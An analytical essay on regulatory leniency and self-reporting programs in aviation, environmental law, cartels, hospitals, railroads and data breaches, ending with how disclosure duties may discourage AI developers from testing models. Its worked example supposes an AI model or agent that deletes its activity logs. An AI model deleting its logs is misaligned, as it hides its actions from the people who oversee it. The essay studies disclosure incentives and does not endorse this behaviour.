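Other terms make the offer less generous. The FAA may use everything in a rejected report as evidence against the company, unless it rejected the report because no violation occurred. An airline that isn't sure whether an inspector will call its conduct reckless therefore takes a risk by reporting it. The agency also ordinarily won't accept a disclosure made during or in anticipation of an inspection, or in connection with an accident or incident. The program thus seems better suited to a violation that nobody has noticed, such as a missed inspection, than to one that has already caused an alarming flight.

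The FAA decides case by case whether to cover a repeat violation, and must check whether an inspector or the company has already found a violation with the same root causes. The program also doesn't cover people who must already report failures and defects under the regulations. The FAA thus offers this leniency for information it might not otherwise receive.

Employees get narrower protection than the company. The policy covers them only if their violation resulted directly from a flaw in the company's practices, they did not act intentionally or recklessly, they told the company immediately, and the company immediately told the FAA. Even then, the FAA may take administrative action, such as sending a warning letter. If any of these conditions is not met, the inspector decides what to do about the employee.

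The program grants leniency only if an airline stops the violation it discloses, and it depends on inspectors to enforce that condition. In 2007, an FAA supervisor failed to do so. Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes, and the supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying them. The planes made about 1,450 more flights before Southwest finished the inspections. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

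The FAA is still extending the program. In May 2026, its *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* added a way for airlines to disclose problems through their safety management systems, the internal procedures they use to find and control risks. The five conditions stay the same, but the schedule for the fix now depends on how dangerous the problem is. Inspectors must have access to the airline's system so they can check the causes and repairs themselves, and FAA staff may not sign nondisclosure agreements.

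### Where to draw the line

All these programs separate honest mistakes from conduct that deserves punishment. Safety experts call this principle just culture, and the psychologist James Reason set it out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a just culture, an organization encourages people to provide safety information, and everyone knows the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty because workers would find it unfair to excuse outrageous conduct.

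To decide whom to blame, Reason recommended asking whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation (the substitution test). If so, punishing the person is useless, because a replacement would be just as likely to make the mistake.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed a scheme that many hospitals and airlines have adopted. It sorts behavior by how the person treated the risk rather than by how much harm resulted. These examples apply it to an aircraft hangar.

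| Behavior | Example | Marx's response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A mechanic loses count of the bolts after an interruption and leaves one loose. | Console the mechanic and improve the process. |
| At-risk behavior, or a risky habit | A mechanic skips the second count, as everyone on the night shift does, and no longer sees the danger. | Coach the mechanic and remove the reasons for the shortcut. |
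| Reckless behavior | A mechanic knows that several bolts are loose and signs off the plane anyway. | Punish the mechanic. |

Risky habits are the hardest of these to handle. They are probably also what a safety department most wants to hear about, because a whole shift may share them. Marx would coach the mechanic who skips the second count. But if the mechanic knows a regulation requires that count, skipping it meets the FAA's definition of intentional conduct: a deliberate act or omission by someone who knows it breaks a rule. The airline might then be unable to use the disclosure program, even if the shortcut was common. The court's coffee cup example raises a similar problem for pilots who report to NASA.

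Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Just Culture* (2007). He argued that people draw the line between error and recklessness afterwards, rather than discovering it in the behavior itself. By then they know how things turned out, and the same act looks more reckless if someone died. He therefore considered the important question to be who draws the line. A mechanic might accept the judgment of a committee that includes other mechanics but fear that of a prosecutor who has never worked in a hangar. If workers don't trust whoever will judge them, a careful definition of recklessness won't persuade them to report.

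### Europe's duty to report

American pilots choose whether to write to NASA, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires many aviation workers to report, including pilots, controllers, engineers, manufacturers' staff, airport workers and ground handlers. When they learn of an event that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, they must report it within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities.

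The duty covers near misses as well as accidents, because the regulation applies to any safety-related event that could endanger people if nobody corrected it. Employers and governments must also run voluntary reporting systems for everything else, including hazards that haven't yet caused an event.

Leape and Abookire found that mandatory reporting systems usually exist to hold people accountable. The European system is mandatory, but its sole stated objective is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Under the regulation's definition of just culture, organizations should not punish front-line workers for acts or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but should not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

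The duty to report comes with several protections. Whoever handles a report must keep confidential the names of the reporter and anyone else it mentions. Employers may not penalize staff because of what a report contains. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they learned about only from a report. The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so these safeguards mainly protect workers, not airlines.

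The protection against punishment has two exceptions. The first is willful misconduct. The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure to take the care the job evidently requires. This second exception applies only if the conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A tired controller who misreads a label would keep the protection, but one who left the radar screen unattended to watch a football match would probably lose it.

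National criminal law still applies too. European aviation organizations promised to promote just culture in the *Just culture declaration* (2018), which the European Transport Workers' Federation published. But the declaration isn't legally binding and covers only what happens inside an organization, so a pilot whose employer is understanding about a mistake may still be prosecuted in a national court.

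Unlike the American waiver, the regulation legally requires workers to report, which may make it easier for a mechanic who reports a colleague's error to face that colleague afterwards. The official list of reportable events also helps people who have noticed something odd but aren't sure it matters.

### What the reports achieved

The clearest evidence that ASRS works comes from small repairs. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots wouldn't taxi onto closed pavement. Another alert that year was about a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait to land. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for it, and the FAA arranged to correct them. NASA lists both cases with the replies it received, so readers can easily trace each repair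 back to a report.

NASA also says the system contributed to much larger changes. These include crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and speak up about problems, and the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans distracting conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. The system also helped lead to equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. It's hard to say how much the reports contributed to these changes, since accident investigations and research also played a part. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

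It is also unclear how much of the reporting the waiver explains. Flight attendants presumably have less to fear from the FAA than private and other general aviation pilots do, yet they filed more reports in June 2026 (2,022). Some people may report because they want someone to fix a problem, or because their airline makes reporting easy. Airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, so some of the growth in reports may come from better software.

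### Why the reports can't measure risk

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. If 1,000 crews stray from their assigned altitude in each of two years, and 10% report it in the first year and 20% in the second, the number of reports doubles even though flying is just as safe.

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports fell by 39% in 2020 because far fewer planes flew during the pandemic, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. The penalty waiver may also skew which incidents pilots report, since they have most to gain from reporting violations that the FAA might discover anyway. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

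The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), an industry group that runs an ASAP program for smaller operators, had a similar difficulty. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that better weather, safer flying and less participation could all have contributed, but the totals alone can't separate their effects. A year later, ACSF concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but could not yet measure how much risk had changed.

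This limitation matters less for finding hazards, because one report of a wrong chart is enough to justify checking it. But a regulator can't tell from a rising number of reports whether an industry is becoming more dangerous or reporting more honestly, so it would be foolish to punish the companies that report most.

### Six pilots and a misaligned signal

Protection from punishment can't help if people don't think to report. On March 4, 2019, a plane flown by CommutAir, a regional airline that flies for United, was trying to land in snow at Presque Isle, Maine. The crew were following the localizer, a radio signal that guides planes to the center of the runway. Deep snow around the antenna had shifted the signal about 200 feet to the right. The plane came down on snow-covered grass between the runway and a taxiway. Three of the 31 people on board had minor injuries.

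The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* confirms that at least six CommutAir pilots, including the first officer of the plane that crashed, had encountered problems with the localizer in the five days before the accident. None had filed an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) report before the crash, although the company's program was voluntary and non-punitive. Four filed one afterwards.

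The pilots' explanations had little to do with punishment. The first officer said the captain on the earlier flight had told him they didn't need to report the discrepancy. Another captain, who had never flown to Presque Isle before, put it down to not knowing the airport. Both crews who later filed reports could apparently see the runway well before landing, so the faulty signal caused them little trouble. CommutAir's head of safety thought the pilots might not have understood how important the fault was, or that they needed to report it.

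One of the six crews did report the problem, telling an air traffic controller about 36 hours before the accident that the signal was off. The controller passed this on to the FAA's technical staff, but a manager there waited for a second pilot to confirm it. When no second report came, the manager assumed the problem had gone away. In fact, no other plane made an instrument flight to the airport until the one that crashed.

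The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to keep descending without having identified the runway, and that the other pilots' failure to report the fault contributed to the accident. With an earlier ASAP report, CommutAir could have warned its crews or stopped them from using that approach in bad weather. After the accident, the airline made it mandatory to report problems with navigation aids, which had previously been voluntary.

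A report also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The August 2026 NASA newsletter that printed the Monterey pilot's account included one from a controller who had watched a small plane cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller begged for someone to review the approach and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data from 2011 to 2024 and found that helicopters had set off collision warnings in airliners near the airport at least once a month. Pilots had been reporting the danger for years, but the FAA did not close the helicopter route until after the crash.

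## What happened when regulators offered companies leniency for confessing?

The aviation programs draw many confessions, but nobody knows how many people would have confessed without the leniency. Researchers have come closer to an answer in other industries by comparing companies that confessed with those that didn't, or the years before a program with the years after. No regulator granted leniency at random, so every comparison has a weakness.

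### The EPA's offer to polluters

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that confess to violations under its Audit Policy. An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, called the gravity component, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. A company that meets every condition of the policy does not pay the gravity component, but the EPA can still recover the savings.

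Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by skipping required tests on a smokestack, and the gravity component of the penalty would be $200,000. If the EPA catches the factory, it owes $250,000. If the factory finds the lapse in a routine audit and confesses, it owes only the $50,000 it saved. If it finds the lapse by chance and confesses, the EPA takes 75% off the gravity component, and the factory owes $100,000. Because the EPA can always take back the savings, a company gains little by planning to break a rule and confess later. Admati and colleagues saw such planning as the danger of generous discounts.

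Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, list the conditions. The main ones are:

- The company found the violation itself, and not through monitoring that the law already requires.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, before the agency or anyone else was likely to find out.
- It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another.
- It had not committed a similar violation in the past several years.
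- The violation caused no serious harm and posed no imminent and substantial danger.

The EPA also gives what Toffel and Short call a "loose assurance" that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The EPA says it has since added an automated system for routine disclosures and special terms for new owners who want to clean up their sites.

Nearly 3,500 facilities confessed to violations between 1997 and 2003, and about 1,500 did in 2005. That year, the EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities and inspected 21,000. Nobody knows how many of the facilities that didn't confess had violations, but it was surely more than a few.

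Many of the confessions were about paperwork violations, such as failing to report chemical emissions or label hazardous waste. Some were more serious, including illegal waste shipments and missing pollution controls. The policy excludes the worst cases, and the legal scholars Pfaff and Sanchirico have argued that it is a bad deal for companies with significant violations.

### Do inspections make companies confess?

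Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested whether the threat of enforcement leads companies to confess by comparing facilities that used the Audit Policy with facilities that didn't. According to a summary in Toffel and Short (2007), *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, a facility was more likely to confess if regulators had recently inspected it, had taken enforcement action against it, or had singled it out for extra scrutiny. *Coerced Confessions* also found more confessions where the law gave companies immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, so leniency seemed to matter as well as the threat of enforcement.

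The EPA sometimes offered leniency and warned of inspections in the same letter. It invited small steel mills to report their violations under the Audit Policy, and told them that it and the states were about to begin inspecting such mills more often. In terms of the earlier inequality, the agency both lowered R, the fine for a company that reports, and raised p, the chance of discovery.

Inspectors go where they expect to find violations, and a facility with more violations has more to confess. Some of the apparent effect of inspections may therefore come from the kind of facility inspectors choose.

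*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* used a different comparison and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that the authorities caught breaking environmental laws in the same period. Large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, and they tended to use it to disclose violations of reporting requirements rather than serious emissions or permit violations.

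The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the disagreement. Companies usually get caught because somebody inspects them, so a group of caught companies will include many that inspectors visit often. Companies that confess could therefore be inspected more often than the average company but no more often than those that were caught. An advantage of this comparison is that every company in it had broken a law, whereas many facilities that never use the Audit Policy may have nothing to report. On balance the evidence favors an effect of inspections, but I don't think these studies alone settle the question.

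### Did the companies that confessed improve?

A company that confesses under the EPA's Audit Policy also commits to looking for violations in future. If it keeps that promise, the EPA gains much more than one admission. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less.

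In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short matched each confessing facility with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. This gave them 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had confessed. They compared how the two groups changed over the next five years.

The study measured pollution by the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. Facilities in that part of the sample had averaged 1.7 releases a year. After confessing, they had about 20% fewer than expected from the comparison group. Inspections under the Clean Air Act fell by 17%.

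Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where abnormal releases and inspections both fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations or enforcement actions, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance, and inspections didn't change. Regulators apparently took a confession as a good sign only when it came from a facility with a clean record.

Companies could not have counted on that reaction. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag. One inspector said a confession would make her less suspicious of a company. Another said it would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

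Matching on past records can't rule out every other explanation for the decline. A company might confess because it has just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced the leaks anyway. The companies also report their own releases, so some of the decline could be a change in what they report. A separate study of 178 chemical plants found that those using the policy had about the same trend in toxic emissions as those that didn't, and that formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. That study covered a single industry and counted emissions generally, not just abnormal releases, so it doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short, but it does make their result look less general.

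### The race to confess to a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. Antitrust authorities offer full leniency to the first member that confesses and provides evidence against the rest. Members that confess later may get a reduced penalty, but not full leniency.

This changes the arithmetic, because each member now has to worry about the others. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and another $30 million in lawsuits from customers, and the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of finding the cartel by themselves. Confessing would spare it the fine but not the lawsuits, so confession costs $30 million and silence costs $13 million on average. The company stays silent. Now suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will confess first. The total chance of exposure rises to 37%, silence costs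 about $48 million, and the company should confess. (The example leaves out the profits from staying in the cartel, which would make the company slower to leave.)

American prosecutors had a leniency policy from 1978, but granting leniency was at their discretion, and by the Justice Department's account only about one company a year applied. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month. Fines and prison sentences for price-fixing were also increasing in those years, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the greater certainty of leniency.

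More leniency applications don't prove that there are fewer cartels, since nobody can count the hidden ones. Miller (2009) tried to address this problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* by modeling how discoveries should change over time. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authorities find 10% of them each year. If leniency raises that rate to 15%, discoveries rise from 10 to 15 a year. If leniency also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries then fall, returning to 10 a year when about 67 cartels remain.

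Miller applied the model to every American cartel case over a 20-year span and found a pattern consistent with better detection and better deterrence. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) describes the result as a rise in discoveries around the time the program began, followed by a return to earlier levels. Discoveries could also have fallen because the authorities had become worse at finding cartels, so the fall alone doesn't show that deterrence improved.

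The European Union introduced leniency in 1996. Borrell, García and colleagues (2019), in *25 Years of Leniency Programs*, report that 60 of 89 cartel investigations by the European Commission began with a leniency application. They also found, using EU and Spanish decisions from 1980 to 2015, that cartels that formed before leniency and ended after its introduction had lasted longer than those that ended before it, while cartels that formed under leniency were shorter-lived.

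The theory predicts the first half of that result, even though it sounds like a failure. When the risk of exposure rises, the least stable cartels break up at once and never appear in the records, so the recorded cases come from the more stable ones. Later, even stable cartels break up sooner. The second half is weaker evidence because the theory allows the long-run average to rise or fall. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they can observe only the cartels that somebody discovered. Long-lived cartels formed in recent years may still be hidden, which would make recent cartels look shorter-lived than they are.

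Brenner's study of 61 EU cartels from 1990 to 2003 was unfavorable to leniency. It found neither an immediate rise in detected cartels nor an increase in their average duration. Most of that period came before 2002, when the EU revised its program to give the first company to confess a firmer promise of immunity. The early program may have been too uncertain to make companies race to confess.

Leniency programs can also attract fewer applicants over time. Applications in the member countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). Applications later recovered somewhat, reaching 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

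One suspected cause is D, the cost of exposure that remains after leniency. Competition Policy International's *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement* notes that customers can usually sue a company for damages however well it cooperated with the authorities, and that applications fell faster in several places that had recently made such suits easier. They also fell steeply elsewhere, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. To limit this cost, the United States has since 2004 let a company that wins leniency and helps the victims with their case pay only the damages it caused, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel.

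Weaker enforcement is another possible cause of the decline in leniency applications. OECD figures that leave out the United States show that leniency applications, surprise raids on companies and total cartel fines all fell between 2015–2017 and 2022–2024. If companies see fewer raids, they have less reason to confess. But fewer confessions can also lead to fewer raids, because a confession often gives the authorities the evidence they need for one. An agency that relies on confessions and stops looking for cartels itself could end up with neither confessions nor cases of its own.

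### Hospitals that admit errors

A Danish law that took effect in January 2004 requires hospital staff to report adverse events, including near misses. Their employer can't discipline them for reporting, the health authorities can't take action against their license for it, and the courts can't punish them for it. Authorities that learn of an error in another way, such as from a patient's complaint, can still act.

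Hospitals submitted several thousand reports in the first year. A decade later the annual national total was well over 100,000, though by then Denmark had extended the system to primary care and invited patients and relatives to report. The growth can't show how much the protection mattered, because the duty to report, the protection and the reporting system all began together, and no comparable group of Danish hospitals went without them. Danish doctors who admitted errors also had less to fear from lawsuits than American doctors would, because since 1992 injured patients in Denmark had been able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

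In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate injuries, admit errors to patients and offer compensation before anyone sued. They continued to defend care they considered reasonable. Their experience is evidence about lawsuits rather than regulatory leniency, because the hospitals were confessing to the people they had harmed and no authority offered to waive a penalty.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007. All rates are monthly averages per 100,000 patient encounters.

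| | Before the program | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The hospitals also spent less on compensation and legal fees, though most hospital lawyers would have predicted the opposite. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan in the later years.

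A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did include comparison hospitals. In 2018, Kachalia and colleagues found that a similar program slowed the growth of new claims and legal costs at some of the four and did not worsen liability at any of them. This result is much more modest than Michigan's, and I think it is a more believable guide to what another hospital should expect. Even so, it is evidence against the common assumption that admitting an error must lead to more lawsuits.

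### The railroads that stayed out

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration began testing a Confidential Close Call Reporting System modeled on aviation's. A worker who runs a stop signal, for example, can report it in confidence. NASA, which later came to run this system as well as aviation's, removes the identifying details, and a committee from the railroad, the union and the government looks for a remedy. The worker is not disciplined for most such errors if nobody was hurt and the railroad hasn't already found out.

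By 2022 only 23 of about 800 American railroads, under 3%, had joined the system. That share slightly understates the system's reach, because Amtrak and some busy commuter lines were among the members. None of the largest freight railroads took part.

A railroad worker gets protection only if the employer has signed an agreement, whereas a pilot can send NASA a report without asking the airline. A railroad that signs gives up some of its power to discipline staff. It may learn about hazards in return, but railroads that declined faced no consequences. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The large freight companies promised to join the program only the next month, after the government publicly pressed them. Norfolk Southern was the first of them to start, in 2024, with about 1,000 workers.

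So the low membership says little about whether railroad workers will report when someone protects them. Most of them never received the offer.

### A duty to admit that data was stolen

American data breach laws rely more on requiring disclosure than on offering leniency. A company must notify customers if thieves steal their personal information, and in many states it must also tell the attorney general, who can sue it for staying silent.

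Kesari (2023) compared rates of identity-theft complaints in states that adopted such laws at different times. The average fall of 10.1% mentioned earlier was for laws that made companies notify the attorney general. Kesari found a fall of 13.1% where states also closed a loophole for encryption. Companies typically don't have to report the theft of encrypted data, since a thief can't read it, but in some states that exemption applied even if the thief had also taken the key.

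The difference between 10.1% and 13.1% is small enough that it may not mean much. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. People who get a letter about a breach may check their accounts and complain about fraud they would have missed, in which case the figures understate how well the laws worked. States that tightened their reporting rules may have improved data security in other ways, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

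The study measures harm, which most research on reporting does not. It can't show how many breaches companies still hid. The laws could have produced the benefit by prompting companies to take more care of their data, even if companies reported no more breaches than before.

### What leniency needed from the threat

Leniency seems to have worked best where a company already had good reason to think that someone would expose it if it stayed silent. An inspector had recently visited the polluter, and the cartel member had a partner who might confess first. Michigan's hospitals faced injured patients who knew that something had gone wrong and could hire a lawyer.

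The railroads were offered leniency without the threat of enforcement, and nearly all of them ignored the offer. Comparing them with price-fixing cartels is only suggestive, because price-fixing and missed stop signals differ in so many ways. *Coerced Confessions* comes closest to a direct test because it measured enforcement and immunity in the same set of facilities. It found that each was associated with more confessions.

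A company also has to believe it will get the leniency. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reviewed nearly two dozen Justice Department cases from the past decade and concluded that credit for confessing had been somewhat unpredictable. Companies that came forward too late paid criminal penalties and surrendered profits averaging roughly $140 million to $170 million. The review could not include companies that kept quiet and were never caught, whose outcomes would matter most to an executive deciding whether to confess.

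Individual workers can take years to trust a promise of protection. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) describes interviews with 15 laboratory workers. Twelve said their organization had a reporting system but people used it only for serious incidents. They mentioned blame, stigma, paperwork and fear of losing their jobs. One worker had splashed HIV samples into an eye and still hesitated to tell a supervisor. Another supervisor, who encouraged reports, said the team took two or three years to stop seeing them as negative, and people still left out minor incidents. The interviewees came from the author's own contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

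The same study includes interviews with five aviation workers. One, who had worked in air traffic control for more than 30 years, recalled that in the early 1990s the law required airports to keep radar and voice recordings for 30 days. Controllers who had made a serious mistake said nothing until the tapes had been recycled, and then talked about it freely. They called this the 30-day club.

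## Can penalties make developers stop looking for dangers?

The controllers in the 30-day club knew what they had done wrong and only had to wait for the tapes to disappear. A company can protect itself more thoroughly by never finding out about a danger. If the law makes it report only the dangers it knows about, a company that hasn't run a test has nothing to report and can't be penalized for concealment. A penalty that makes companies disclose what they know may therefore also discourage them from testing.

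### A test that doesn't pay

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for a dangerous flaw, such as a tendency to delete its activity logs. There is a 0.2 chance that the model has the flaw, and if it does, the test will certainly find it. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

- The test costs 1.
- Revealing and fixing the flaw would cost 30. The repair accounts for 10, and lawsuits, lost customers and other results of the disclosure account for 20.
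- If nobody finds the flaw, there is a 0.05 chance that it causes an accident for which the developer must pay 400.

Testing costs 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 on average, while not testing costs 0.2 × 0.05 × 400 = 4. The developer will therefore skip the test unless skipping it carries an expected penalty above 3. If the regulator had an even chance of noticing a skipped test, the fine would have to exceed 6.

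The 30 doesn't include a fine, so the developer still wouldn't run this test even if the regulator forgave every flaw it heard about. Other changes would make a difference.

| What changes | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | No |
| The developer may fix the flaw without reporting it | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The other costs of disclosure fall from 20 to 4 | 3.8 | 4 | Yes |
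| Courts double the damages if the developer never tested | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| A bad result also delays a launch, at a cost of 20 | 11 | 4 | No |

The developer would run the test and quietly repair the flaw if it had no duty to report. Because the duty leads it to skip the test, the public gets neither the report nor the repair. This leaves the public worse off if the accident would really do 2,000 of damage, since the developer saves 3 by skipping a test that would have prevented 20 of expected harm.

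Doubling the damages works here, but not for accidents that would bankrupt the company anyway.

### Why firms learn less when they must tell

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is hiding dangers or never looked for any.

In an example adapted from their appendix, a product costs nothing to make and is worth $50 to nine out of ten customers and $70 to the tenth. There is an 80% chance that the product is the safer kind, which does an average of $40 of harm to each buyer, and a 20% chance that it is the more dangerous kind, which does an average of $60. The firm is not liable for the harm.

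Suppose first that firms must disclose what they learn. Buyers expect $44 of harm from an untested product, so the firm can sell it to everyone for $6. If a test shows that the product is the safer kind, the firm can charge everyone $10. If it is the more dangerous kind, only one customer in ten will buy it, also for $10, so the firm earns $1 per potential customer. A firm that tests earns an average of $8.20 per potential customer, so the test is worth $2.20 per potential customer.

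Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. Firms with bad results stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from firms that never tested. Buyers therefore expect about $46.67 of harm from any silent firm's product and will pay only $3.33. A firm that tests earns $10 after a good result and $3.33 after a bad one, or $8.67 on average. An untested firm earns $3.33, so the test is worth about $5.33. If it costs $4 per customer, firms will test when they may keep the result private, but not when they must publish it.

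The right to stay silent makes testing more valuable to firms because a bad result hurts a firm less if it can withhold it. It also makes buyers suspicious of every silent firm, which hurts firms that haven't tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that firms always gain more from testing under voluntary disclosure, but that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure may be better for the public. They couldn't find a simple way to tell which.

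This argument for voluntary disclosure in AI is weaker than it first appears. In the model, the public benefits from the extra tests because firms publish more good news, whereas a safety regulator mostly wants the bad news. The extra tests would help the regulator if firms acted privately on bad results, as the developer in the table does. But the firms in the model can't, because they choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is.

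The buyers in the model bear the harm themselves, so they have a reason to distrust a seller that discloses nothing. But if an AI system helps somebody build a weapon, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, and its customers may not care what it tested.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability. Buyers know that the firm will compensate them for any injury, so a bad test result doesn't drive them away. That would remove much of the developer's reason to avoid the test, but only if the developer could pay for all the harm and customers cared only about compensation. A hospital that had read about an agent deleting its logs would probably want a different agent, however well insured the developer was.

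### The studies in the chemical companies' files

American chemical law has required companies to disclose evidence of risk, but generally not to test for it. Since 1977, companies have had to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The agency wanted these reports before anyone was sure, and it advised companies to consider immediately reporting tumors or birth defects in test animals, even if the chemical was still in development and they believed nobody was exposed to it. Evidence that an unreleased AI model is dangerous is much the same kind of information.

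By 1991, recent enforcement cases had led the EPA to conclude that some companies were wrongly explaining away such results. Some companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing their old studies. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so withholding a study for a year could in principle cost a company more than $9 million. A company that searched its old studies took the same sort of risk as the developer that tests its model.

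The EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation, but it offered a one-time amnesty. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) sets out the terms. A company that signed up agreed to search its files, hand over everything reportable, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company that found 10 human studies and 100 animal studies would owe $750,000. One that found only animal studies would reach the cap at the 167th and pay nothing for the rest.

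The EPA announced that it would pursue violations by companies that did not join the amnesty. It also kept the right to impose its ordinary penalties on participants that left out a study they should have submitted. The original agreement treated every submitted study as a violation, which might have worried companies facing lawsuits. In April 1991, the EPA revised the terms so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation (EPA, 1991).

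By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. *Toxic Deception* (1996), by Dan Fagin and Marianne Lavelle, gives the number of studies as more than 10,000, or over 80 per company. The EPA received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk between 1977 and the end of 2025, including those from the amnesty. One notice may contain several studies, so the two counts don't match exactly, but the amnesty produced a large share of everything the agency has received under this rule.

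Companies and the EPA disagreed about what the law covered, and the terms encouraged companies to hand over doubtful cases, because paying $6,000 for a borderline study was much safer than leaving it out and risking the full penalty. The 10,000 submissions therefore don't show that companies had deliberately hidden that many dangerous results. Even so, the response suggests that companies had kept a great deal of information in their files under a serious threat of punishment, and that a modest, predictable charge led them to disclose much of it.

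The amnesty could reach only existing studies. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay by former EPA managers, explains that companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical but did not have to include any test data. EPA scientists learned to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure instead. For chemicals already on the market, GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the law generally left the EPA with the costly job of obtaining data. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

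The reports could be very valuable when companies did run tests. In the late 1990s, substantial-risk notices alerted the EPA to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that had serious effects on animals and had spread through people and wildlife worldwide. The American manufacturer then stopped making it. A company might be reluctant to commission a study that could lead to the loss of a product.

None of this proves that the duty to report reduced testing. Toxicity studies are expensive, so many companies might have avoided them anyway. Nearly all the notices the EPA receives come from large and medium-sized companies, which the agency attributes mainly to their ability to pay for such tests. A small manufacturer may therefore have filed no notices only because it has never run the tests.

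### Investigations that leave little in writing

A company may also investigate a problem but avoid writing down what it learns. In American lawsuits, legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. After a cyberattack, companies therefore often have an outside lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping that courts will treat their findings as part of the legal advice.

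Having lawyers arrange an investigation may not keep its findings confidential. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give an investigators' report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. The bank already had a contract with the same investigators, and it had shared the report with regulators and about 50 employees. The court thought the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would conclude from this that it is safest to show a report to few people, or not to have one written at all.

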